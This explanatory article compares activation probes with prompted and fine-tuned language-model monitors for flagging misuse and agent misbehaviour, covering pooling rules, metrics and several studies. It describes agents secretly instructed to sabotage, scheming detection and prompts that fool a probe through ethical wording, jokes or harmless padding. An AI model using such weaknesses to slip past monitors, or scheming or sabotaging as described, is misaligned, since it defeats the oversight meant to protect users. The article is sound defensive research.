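# Do probes on a model's internals beat simple baselines for monitoring deployed AI systems?

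## What is a probe, and which baselines does it have to beat?

A probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers a neural network computes internally. AI companies use probes to monitor deployed language models. As the model processes a conversation, the probe converts these numbers into a score, and a high score raises an alarm. Google uses such probes to detect misuse in user-facing versions of its Gemini model, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

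The obvious alternative to a probe is to ask a second language model whether anything in the conversation is wrong. A developer can also train that model for the task. Researchers call such methods baselines, meaning the standard a new technique has to beat to be worth using. These baselines are simple to set up, but the second model may have billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while a basic probe has a few thousand.

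### What monitors look for and what a flag sets off

Much monitoring targets misuse by users. Anthropic runs automated classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists their targets: offensive cybersecurity work, a large part of dual-use biology, attempts to copy the model through its outputs, and a few tasks in frontier AI development. The classifiers check everything the model takes in, so a web page or an attached file can trigger them as easily as the user's own words.

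Misuse is often hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Anthropic's published policy for its cybersecurity classifiers sorts requests into four grades. Ransomware is in the most serious grade, which the classifiers should always block. Penetration testing is in the next grade. Professionals do it every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Scanning public systems is in a lower-risk grade that the classifiers still block fairly often, and debugging or patching should pass. Any monitor needs a written description or labelled examples to separate misuse from ordinary work.

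Monitors also cover what the model writes. The model may refuse a harmful request, so Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) label each stretch of a conversation separately in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They want their probe's score to rise on the request, drop during a refusal, and rise again if the model later starts to help.

The model itself can also misbehave, especially when it works as an agent that runs commands and edits files. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026) describes a monitor, built with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviews the actions and written reasoning of the company's own coding agents after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system with activation probes at the bottom, a model-based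 reviewer above them and human responders at the top.

Systems respond to a monitor's flag in different ways. On Fable 5, a weaker Claude model answers in place of the blocked one by default, and if users switch this off, the conversation pauses instead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a flag from the first probe only sends the exchange to a check that takes more compute. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a software library that lets operators choose between a probe that can abort the reply and one that only records its findings in the background. False alarms must be far rarer when a flag cuts users off than when it starts a second check.

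### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token has a list of numbers called its activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token at each layer. The layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so the word "payload" has different activations in a question about freight than in one about malware, a difference that a keyword filter can't detect.

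To train a probe, a developer collects texts labeled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, and saves the activations from one layer, often near the middle. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of Llama-3.3-70B on held-out training data and chose layer 31. Training the probe doesn't change the model's weights.

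The simplest version is the linear probe. It has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant called the bias. Write x for a token's activation, w for the weights and b for the bias. The token's score is then

s = w·x + b

where w·x means: multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. A function called the sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. If the result exceeds a threshold, the probe raises a flag.

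Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 8,192, and training had produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. A token with x = (1.5, 0.2, 0.4) scores 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 1 = 2.0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags this token. Another token with x = (0.1, 0.9, 0.6) scores −1.4, which becomes 0.20, so the probe doesn't flag it.

Training finds w and b by penalising wrong answers, usually with cross-entropy, which is −log σ(s) for a harmful example and −log(1 − σ(s)) for a harmless one. The first token above, at 0.88, has a penalty of 0.13 if its label is "harmful" and 2.13 if its label is "harmless". An algorithm adjusts w and b until the total penalty over all examples stops falling. For a linear probe this is ordinary logistic regression, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than those near it.

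Some probes are more complex. The one by Alfano and colleagues contains a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from token to token. It has about 350,000 parameters, still far fewer than the 501 billion in Beam, the model it monitors. In one trace they show, the score starts near zero and climbs over 19 tokens as the user's request unfolds, and the probe flags the request at the first token where the score passes the threshold.

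### Turning many token scores into one

A conversation has hundreds or thousands of tokens, but the label usually applies to the whole conversation, so the token scores have to be combined. This step is called pooling. Mean pooling averages the scores. Last-token pooling keeps only the final score, because the last activation can contain information from all the earlier tokens. Maximum pooling keeps the highest score, so a single high-scoring token can determine the result.

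Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns the weights. The probe has two weight vectors, q and v. For each token t, v gives a value v·xₜ, much like the score of a linear probe, and q determines how much that token counts:

pooled score = Σₜ exp(q·xₜ)(v·xₜ) / Σₜ exp(q·xₜ) + b

The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to one. Each new token only adds one term to each of the top and bottom sums, so the probe can update its output during a reply without reprocessing earlier text. Kramár and colleagues use several such pairs of vectors and add up the results.

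The rules can give different results for the same text. Suppose a text has three tokens: the harmless one from the toy example, then the alarming one, then a third with x = (0.4, 0.6, 0.2), which scores −0.7. For attention pooling, let v equal the earlier w and let q = (1, 0, 0), which gives more weight to tokens with a larger first number. The three tokens then get weights of 0.16, 0.63 and 0.21.

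| Pooling rule | Pooled score | After the sigmoid | Flag at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.03 | 0.49 | No |
| Last token | −0.70 | 0.33 | No |
| Maximum | 2.00 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Attention | 0.90 | 0.71 | Yes |

The best pooling rule depends on the task. McKenzie and colleagues compared rules for spotting "high-stakes" conversations, those whose text suggests that significant harm could result, such as requests for medical advice. Attention pooling did best overall, with mean pooling close behind, and last-token pooling consistently did badly. They think this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. Maximum pooling nearly matched the best rules on one set of doctor–patient dialogues, where a few specific words may be enough to identify the stakes.

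Learned weights can also cause errors. In one example, the attention probe correctly gave the word "jammer" a high value but put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes", so it classed the request as low-stakes. Very long inputs cause separate problems, and researchers have designed additional pooling rules to handle them.

### How a diagnostic tool became a monitor

Probes began as tools for studying neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to successive layers of image-recognition networks to learn where the right answer becomes easy to extract. The probes take these readings without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block listed. Work on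 language models followed, and Khatri's brief survey includes probes for whether a model treats a statement as true, for honesty, and for "sleeper agent" behaviour, which a hidden trigger sets off. In 2025, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used probes to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, with little extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) used probes in a safeguard meant for production, and Google's deployment dates from about the same time.

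According to the 2016 paper, deeper layers cannot contain more information about a picture than the picture itself does, but they rearrange that information until a very simple classifier can use it. The same goes for text. A model's activations on a conversation contain nothing about the conversation that a careful reader could not, in principle, work out from the words. On questions about the conversation, a probe has the advantage of using processing that the monitored model has already done. A language-model monitor has to process the conversation again, but it may do so better or have clearer instructions about what to look for. The comparison changes for questions about the monitored model itself, because its activations also depend on its weights, which the transcript does not reveal.

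Khatri repeats a warning from the early literature that a probe may learn the task from its training labels instead of detecting something the model already represents. That invalidates a scientist's measurement of what the model represents, but an operator can still use the probe as long as its alarms are correct. If the probe has learned a shortcut, though, its alarms may become unreliable when the traffic changes.

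### The rivals and what each one needs

A prompted monitor needs a capable language model and a description of the task. Kramár and colleagues put a fixed set of instructions in front of the user's text, sent both to a Gemini model, and extracted the verdict from its reply. McKenzie and colleagues used a different method because the models often refused to discuss the material. They gave each model two prewritten answers, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes, and measured the probability the model assigned to each. Comparing the two probabilities gives a score between 0 and 1, like a probe's.

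A prompted monitor needs no training, but the wording of its prompt can matter. McKenzie and colleagues wrote four versions of their instructions and chose one for each model based on its results on labelled development data. The choice could make a large difference, especially for the smaller models. Kramár and colleagues, however, tried eight alternatives to their prompt and found no significant improvement. The builder of a prompted monitor will still want some labelled examples to choose the prompt, and a carelessly worded prompt is a weak baseline for a probe to beat.

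A fine-tuned classifier needs labels and a training run. McKenzie and colleagues took language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, replaced the final layer that predicts the next word with a linear classifier, and trained the whole model on the same synthetic conversations as their probes. The new layer works like a linear probe, but fine-tuning also changes every layer beneath it, while training a probe leaves those layers unchanged. Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, is a fine-tuned classifier that sorts prompts and replies by a list of hazards.

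The remaining option is to ask the monitored model itself. The operator adds a question to the end of the conversation, such as whether the request is malicious. The model can answer in words, or a probe can read the activations that the question produces. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) examines the second approach, known as prompted probing. Asking the monitored model saves compute because it has already processed the conversation and only has to process the added question. McKenzie and colleagues note this saving for their largest prompted monitor, which is the same model they probe, but say it is unclear how much the change of format would affect its performance.

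| Monitor | What the operator has to supply | Works through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples and access to the monitored model's activations | No |
| Prompted monitor | A description of the task and a second language model | Yes |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Labelled examples, a second language model and a training run | Yes |
| Question to the monitored model, answered in words | A question | Yes |
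| Question to the monitored model, with a probe on the result | A question, labelled examples and access to activations | No |

For many users, the requirement in the last column rules out a probe, however accurate it is. A business that rents a model through an API (an interface that takes in text and returns text) never receives the activations, so it cannot run a probe on that model. It could run the transcript through an open model and probe that one, but then it pays for a second model after all, and the activations come from a model that didn't write the replies.

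Running a probe takes engineering work even for an operator with full access to the model. Programs that serve language models process many users' requests in one batch, and the mix changes at every step. Khatri's library therefore has to work out which request and token each row of numbers in the batch belongs to. On vLLM, a popular serving program, a stop command also takes effect late, so the model produces at least one more token after the probe fires.

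Most labels now come from language models. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their training conversations and label both those and the test sets. Alfano and colleagues trained on more than a million labelled stretches of agent activity. A language model answered a chain of policy questions about each stretch, which received a label only if every plausible sequence of answers led to the same verdict. A probe trained this way partly learns to imitate a slow, careful prompted monitor, so comparing it with a quick prompted monitor partly tests how well it reproduces the slow monitor's judgements. A high test score can also partly reflect agreement with the labelling model, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, although people who checked samples of their labels largely agreed with GPT-4o.

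### Counting hits and false alarms

At a given threshold, a monitor's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either.

Suppose three harmful conversations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three harmful conversations and wrongly flags one of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm but catches only one harmful conversation.

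When researchers want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, they usually use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The six conversations above form nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation. The harmful one scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is about 0.78. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A monitor that returns only a verdict, like the prompted Gemini models of Kramár and colleagues, has a single TPR and a single FPR because it has no threshold to adjust.

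A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose one monitor scores 90% of harmful conversations above every harmless one and ranks the other 10% randomly among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A second monitor that scores every harmful conversation above 95% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 5% also has an AUROC of 0.95. At an FPR of 1%, the first monitor catches about 90% of harmful conversations and the second catches none. AUROC averages over all false positive rates, including rates like 30% and 80%, at which few operators would let a monitor block anyone.

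A milder version of this happens in practice. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on their test sets, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases.

Even a 1% FPR may be far too high, because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of which are harmful, and its monitor has a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1%. The monitor catches 50 of the harmful conversations and also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in 200 is real. On a test set of 1,000 conversations, half of them harmful, the same monitor would produce 250 real alarms and 5 false ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be real. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets this way, half high-stakes and half low-stakes. Balancing doesn't affect the TPR, FPR or AUROC, but the mix of real and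 false alarms on a balanced test set is a poor guide to the mix a reviewer would see in deployment.

It also matters whether false alarms are counted per token or per session, because a probe that scores every token has thousands of chances to raise one in a long session. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their threshold so that the probe flags at most 5% of the harmless sessions in their validation data. They chose difficult sessions, so ordinary traffic should set off fewer alarms.

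Where to set the threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs by minimising a weighted mix of both kinds, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead chose to block a wider range of harmless cybersecurity requests than it had with earlier models, in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. McKenzie and colleagues consider an FPR of 20% to 40% reasonable if a flag only triggers a closer look by another monitor. The tolerable rate is much lower when a flag leads to a refusal. Over one month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's combined system of probes and classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

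## Is a probe as accurate as a second language model?

A probe's accuracy relative to a second language model depends mostly on which model it is compared with and how much labelled data the probe had. Probes trained on synthetic text and tested on conversations from other sources are roughly as accurate as language models of about 10 billion parameters, but less accurate than a well-prompted model of 70 billion. With plenty of labelled data for the task, probes have outscored much larger models, including some from 2026, but the language models in those experiments usually had only a prompt.

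### A test on unfamiliar conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes on Llama-3.3-70B with six prompted models and four fine-tuned ones, all from the Llama and Gemma families. They trained the probes and the fine-tuned models on the same 8,000 or so short messages. When they simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, certain words distinguished the two kinds. So they first had it generate pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, such as a science class that finds a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea and another class that is losing interest in its compost. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in each situation might send, in four languages and a range of tones. Some telltale words remained, and a classifier that only counts words still labels 88.9% of the training data correctly.

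The six test sets, which came from other sources, contain chats with harmful requests, dialogues in which a model uses software tools, medical reports, doctor–patient conversations, social-media posts about mental health, and prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies. Their average lengths range from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with about 99 for the synthetic messages. The probe's AUROC is above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and averages 0.916 on the six outside sets. A classifier based on word statistics does far worse on the outside sets, so the probe has learned more than vocabulary.

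Whether the probe beat a language model depended on the model's size. The probe beat every model of 1 billion parameters, prompted or fine-tuned. It also beat the prompted Llama-3.1-8B and both the prompted and fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B. It lost to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and to the two largest prompted models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

Prompting Llama-3.3-70B directly gave an average AUROC of 0.929, slightly better than a probe on its activations. But the paper reports these averages inconsistently. Another table gives 0.970 for the same prompted model, and 0.916 instead of 0.877 for prompted Llama-3.1-8B. With the higher figures, the 8B model ties with the probe, and the 70B model's lead over the probe is four times as large.

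The language models do better still when false alarms have to be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best language model detects 55% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best probe detects 43%. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B beats the probe at this setting, although its AUROC is lower than the probe's in the main results.

The averages also hide large differences between test sets. The probes clearly beat everything except Llama-3.3-70B on the prompts written to provoke harmful replies, but they lost to almost every rival on the mental-health posts, including most of the 1-billion-parameter models. McKenzie and colleagues can't fully explain these losses, but they found that the probes raised false alarms on short posts without context, such as "What's the schedule?", and on long posts about depression in which some sentences only discuss ways of coping.

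### Was the comparison fair?

Using GPT-4o's labels throughout favours the probes and the fine-tuned models, which were trained on thousands of examples GPT-4o had labelled. The prompted models' instructions never defined "high-stakes", so those models could lose points by interpreting it differently from GPT-4o. That may matter a good deal for such a vague concept. When the researchers labelled samples by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time. The largest prompted models still performed best, despite this disadvantage.

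The prompted models had an advantage too. The researchers chose the prompts using development data from four of the six outside sources, while the probes in the main comparison trained only on synthetic messages. The test was also easier than real traffic for every monitor, because the researchers removed conversations that GPT-4o rated near the middle of a ten-point scale.

Better training might have raised the fine-tuned models' scores. Gemma-3-12B did worse than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers attribute this partly to limited tuning of Gemma's training settings. Changing the batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update, raised Gemma's AUROC on the tool-use dialogues from below 0.7 to about 0.9. The researchers didn't fine-tune the two largest models, for technical reasons.

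Further training put the probe ahead of prompted Llama-3.3-70B on the four sources that had development data. The researchers took the probe they had trained on synthetic messages and continued training it on a few labelled examples from the same sources as the test. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved it significantly, though it took more to overtake Llama. Even with 256 examples from the test sources, a probe that had also trained on synthetic messages did better than one that hadn't.

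This is good evidence that an operator should collect examples from its own traffic, but weaker evidence that a probe beats a language model, because the language models weren't given the same examples. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't train the fine-tuned models further on these examples. The prompted models had no examples in their prompts. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B might have remained more accurate than the probe if it had also been trained on 256 examples.

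### Where the words mislead the probe

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 prompts designed to confuse their attention probe. In one, a user asks whether it was wrong to fetch a food delivery through the emergency exit. The probe classes this as high-stakes, but as low-stakes if the word "emergency" is deleted. Ethical language can lower the score, so a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering" may be classed as low-stakes. Jokes sometimes lower the score of a serious request, and so does harmless surrounding text, as when a user asks for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

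Some of these errors match word patterns in the training data, where "emergency" and "crisis" are among the best predictors of a high-stakes label and "minor" and "simple" are among the best predictors of a low-stakes one. The researchers found that a phrase like "minor wound" could lower the probe's score even when the situation was serious. They report these failures only for the probe, so it's unclear how many of the prompts a language model would also have misclassified.

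### The same training data for every monitor

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the imbalance in labels by training their probes and their language-model classifiers on the same data. The monitors were given only the user's prompt and had to detect attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The training set contained about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The researchers generated these with Claude 3.5 models and disguised many of them with ciphers, other languages and jailbreak templates.

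The researchers compared the probes with four smaller models from the same family as the monitored model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Running these smaller models takes about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as running Sonnet. The researchers fine-tuned each one for the task and also fine-tuned a full copy of Sonnet.

The harmful half of the test contained about 4,000 disguised biology questions, some with disguises that weren't in the training data, and about 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier safeguard. The harmless half included many questions that only look dangerous, so false alarms should be rarer on ordinary traffic.

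The study measures performance with a log-space AUROC. In an ordinary AUROC, false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% make up only about a tenth of the result. The log-space version uses that range alone and stretches its lower end, so that the stretch from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. With u as the base-10 logarithm of the FPR, and the area scaled so that a perfect monitor gets 1, the formula is

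log-space AUROC = ½ ∫ TPR(10ᵘ) du, from u = −3 to u = −1

Two monitors with the same ordinary AUROC of 0.95 can score very differently on this measure. One that catches 90% of harmful prompts even at the lowest FPR scores 0.90. One that catches none until the FPR reaches 5%, and all of them after that, scores only 0.15, because 5% is 85% of the way along the stretched axis. Random guessing scores about 0.02.

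On this measure, the two best probes ranked between the 2% classifier and the 9% classifier. One takes the maximum of a moving average of the token scores, and the other reads the activations after a question added to the prompt. A third probe, which averages over the whole prompt, did worse than the 0.6% classifier.

The averaging probe fails because harmful content may take up only a small part of a prompt. Suppose 20 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt ask about a weapon and score 5 each, while the other 980 score −1 each. The average is (100 − 980) / 1,000 = −0.88, which looks harmless, but the 20 tokens alone would average 5. The moving-average probe is trained the same way and differs only in how it combines scores when in use, so the pooling rule accounts for the gap between the two probes. Length also matters in the Gemini comparison by Kramár and colleagues.

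With equal labels, a good probe was as accurate as a fine-tuned classifier a few percent of the main model's size. Larger classifiers were more accurate than the probe. The smaller ones might have improved with more training, since each had trained on an amount of data proportional to its size. Cunningham and colleagues note that training small models for much longer, or training them to imitate a large one, could shift the comparison in their favour.

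### Retraining only the last layer

The best low-compute monitor in the study was a hybrid of a probe and a fine-tuned classifier. Cunningham and colleagues copied the main model's last layer and trained the copy to classify the prompt, leaving the layers below unchanged. The system adds a question about biological harm at the end of the conversation, and the retrained copy completes the answer with "harmful" or "not". The original last layer still generates replies, so the training can't damage the model's ordinary behaviour.

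This monitor performed about as well as the 25% classifier, and close to a copy of the main model with every layer retrained. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. In earlier experiments, linear probes had worked well up to the final layer, which suggests that the lower layers had already largely distinguished harmful prompts from others. A whole layer can also do more with their output than a weighted sum can, such as combining information from different tokens before classifying the prompt.

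On the training distribution, the partly retrained models had much higher losses than fully trained models that performed equally well on the test. Their losses were similar to those of far smaller classifiers, which did far worse on the test. Cunningham and colleagues think the large model underneath helps the retrained layer handle prompts unlike those in training. If so, an operator who picks a monitor by its score on data like the training set could reject the better one.

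### Probes that beat older language models

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, report a clear win for probes. Their main subject is a more flexible kind of probe, the truncated polynomial classifier. It extends the weighted sum of a linear probe with terms in which activations act in combination:

score = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

Here z is the average of the activations over all tokens, k runs from 2 to 5, r runs from 1 to 64, and b, w, λ and u are learned during training. The terms with k = 2 multiply activations in pairs, those with k = 3 in threes, and so on. In one example, a user asks Gemma-3-27B how to make a nuclear bomb, and one activation raises the score in combination with a second activation but lowers it in combination with a third. In a linear probe, its contribution wouldn't depend on the other activations.

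The researchers train the linear part first, freeze it, and then train one power at a time. An operator can therefore stop after any term and still have a working probe. They can use more terms only when more computation is available or the early terms give an uncertain result.

They trained on WildGuardMix, a public collection of about 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts, many of them designed to get around safeguards. The test set has about 1,700 more prompts from the same collection. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with the TPR:

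F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

Some of their results, with probes on layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B:

| Monitor | Parameters | F1 on WildGuardMix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial probe | 1.4 million | 88.5 |
| Linear probe | 5,377 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | Not published | 86.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, prompted | Not published | 83.2 |
| o3-mini, prompted | Not published | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 76.9 |
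| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 69.9 |

The linear probe's lead over GPT-4o mini is only a handful of prompts and could easily be chance. Its leads over the two guard models (fine-tuned safety filters) are much larger. The polynomial terms explain little of these leads, since they raised the linear probe's F1 by between 0.04 and 1.35 points across four monitored models, each at its best layer.

The training data probably explains more. The probes were trained on tens of thousands of examples of what this collection counts as harmful. The prompted models were given a short instruction to apply a "standard LLM safety policy", which Oldfield and colleagues say they did little to optimise. The guard models had been trained on other definitions of harm. The prompted models were also all small or old by 2026 standards.

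The same probes lost much of their advantage on other collections. On ToxicChat, which consists of real user prompts, the linear probe caught 79% of the toxic prompts, but only 33% of its flags were correct. Its F1, the harmonic mean of those two figures, was about 46%, compared with 58% for the polynomial probe. Precision was low partly because only about 7% of the prompts are toxic.

Much of the trouble comes from how harm is defined. ToxicChat labels a request for bikini wallpapers as harmless, but the polynomial probe flagged it. Oldfield and colleagues consider such flags reasonable but conclude that their probes had learned one dataset's standard for what to allow. An operator can give a prompted model a new policy by rewriting its instructions, but needs new labels to do the same for a probe. The study didn't run the language models on ToxicChat, so it doesn't show whether they would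 have outperformed the probes there.

### Comparisons with current models

Two studies from late 2026 tested probes against much stronger language models. Alfano and colleagues compared their recurrent probe on Beam with three prompted models: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model received a cybersecurity policy and rated every stretch of an agent's session from 0 to 100, with the earlier part of the session as context. The test set had 6,282 sessions with about 25,000 harmful stretches.

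The researchers set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless validation sessions, or at most 1% at a stricter setting. The table shows the share of harmful cases each monitor then caught, with the share of harmless cases it flagged in brackets.

| Test and setting | Probe | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stretches, 5% | 93.1% (10.8%) | 72.7% (7.2%) | 60.6% (5.1%) | 52.0% (3.5%) |
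| Whole sessions, 5% | 94.1% (5.4%) | 92.6% (5.9%) | 90.7% (5.3%) | 85.8% (4.8%) |
| Whole sessions, 1% | 80.2% (1.0%) | 64.9% (1.2%) | 73.3% (1.3%) | 40.1% (0.5%) |
| Isolated requests, 1% | 67.6% (2.0%) | 57.6% (0.1%) | 62.2% (0.3%) | 52.7% (0.1%) |

The probe's biggest lead is on single stretches, though it also flagged more harmless ones. A fairer measure is the area under the curve up to a false positive rate of 10%, which Alfano and colleagues rescale so that chance scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The probe still scores higher, at 0.884 against 0.781 for Kimi K3. Some of its apparent false alarms may also be correct. The researchers looked at stretches in harmful sessions that the probe had flagged but that were labelled harmless, and many seemed to contain harmful content.

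The probe has almost no lead over Kimi K3 on whole sessions at the 5% setting. A harmful session in this test contains about nine harmful stretches on average, and a monitor only has to catch one of them to flag the session, so Kimi K3 can miss a quarter of the stretches and still flag almost every harmful session. The probe's extra accuracy on stretches is useful to an operator who wants to stop an agent at the right moment, but at this setting it would add little for one who reviews sessions afterwards.

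The language models did better on isolated requests from a public benchmark, which differ from the long agent sessions used to train the probe. In the table, the probe catches more of these requests but raises at least seven times as many false alarms. Over the range up to an FPR of 10%, all three language models scored higher than the probe, at 0.877 to 0.893 against 0.867. They also raised fewer false alarms on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, flagging at most 0.09% at the 5% setting, compared with the probe's 0.56%. In this test, however, the language models evaluated each session as a whole, while the probe scored every token.

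Alfano and colleagues' probe also had an advantage, because the slow labelling process that produced its training labels produced the test labels too. An attention probe trained on the same labels scored 0.786 on single stretches, about the same as Kimi K3, so the recurrent probe's clear lead comes from both its data and its architecture.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage by the monitored model itself. They ran agents on ordinary software tasks and, in some runs, secretly instructed them to do something harmful as well. The monitors had to identify the steps after the agent began the hidden task. The tests covered 700 runs in SHADE-Arena and 3,140 in BashArena, two collections of simulated workplaces for agents.

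The training data was quite different from the test. It consisted of about 163,000 transcripts, mostly conversations, labeled by whether the model had stated something it knew to be false. To apply the probes to an agent, the researchers added a question after each step, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The baselines were two text monitors, Kimi K3 and the agent's own model, which each read the transcript and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

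The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena, and the best text monitor reached 0.977. In BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These gaps are small, but at an FPR of 1%, the best probe for each of the three largest agents caught more harmful steps than any text monitor. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3 did.

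This is the most impressive win for probes against current models, because the probes had to cope with a large change of task. But the experiment also favoured them. The text monitors didn't receive the agent's written reasoning, which can reveal a plan before the agent acts. Hollinsworth and colleagues left it out because they expect such reasoning to become less informative in future models, but operators can often use it today. The results also use the best of four probe designs for each agent, so the probes' scores benefit somewhat from luck.

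The researchers could not properly test the strongest closed models. They tried Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as monitors, but the companies' own safeguards blocked so many requests that both did worse than the best open models. This blocking is an obstacle for outside operators, but the results are weak evidence of how well these models would judge the transcripts if they could read all of them, as they could inside the companies that built them.

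### What decides the result

A language model's size matters most when the model is small. In the comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters was clearly less accurate than the probe, while one with 70 billion was more accurate. The choice among leading models may matter less. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no significant difference in how well GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro detect scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals that the user doesn't share.

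A probe's accuracy also depends on the size of the monitored model, which determines the quality of the activations. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.887 on the high-stakes test sets, compared with 0.916 for one on the 70-billion-parameter model. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes did far worse on the smallest model of each family they tried. A company that deploys a small model can still use a large one to read its transcripts, so in that case a language-model monitor has more room to improve than a probe.

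Changing the prompt can also change the ranking. When McKenzie and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B reason before answering, its average AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.959, enough to overtake the probe. The same change lowered Llama-3.3-70B's average from 0.970 to 0.928. Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning but little work on its prompt, scored 0.960, below the best score for the older Llama model, whose prompt had received more work.

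This may help to explain why an OpenAI study of GPT-4o found that some probes beat prompting. McKenzie and colleagues suggest two reasons why their own results differed. OpenAI trained its probes on real data that was closer to the test data, and McKenzie and colleagues used better prompts for the models they compared with probes. Either difference would favour OpenAI's probes, but the two studies differ in too many ways to separate the effects.

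A probe that is complex enough can keep improving as labels are added. With 10,000 labelled stretches, the recurrent probe of Alfano and colleagues did no better than a simpler one that scores each token separately. With more stretches it outperformed the simpler probe, and it was still improving at about a million. A small operator with a few hundred labels shouldn't expect the same advantage over a language model.

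Training on labelled examples improves language models too, but neither of the late-2026 studies fine-tuned its text monitors. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, give an idea of how much fine-tuning could matter. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer with a single token whether a user was seeking help with a cyberattack. The trained model's AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.94 when it reasoned before answering, which it had not been trained to do.

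The labels can even come from a different task. Training a model on cyberattack requests improved its ability to spot dangerous actions by AI agents 75% as much as training it on such actions directly. A fine-tuned Kimi K3 might therefore close much of the gap to the probes, but it might also become worse at answering other questions. After training on harmful requests, one of Martin and Roger's models kept answering "yes" to them even when the question was whether the user was French. Further training on general instructions largely corrected this.

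## What if the monitored model is asked about its own conversation?

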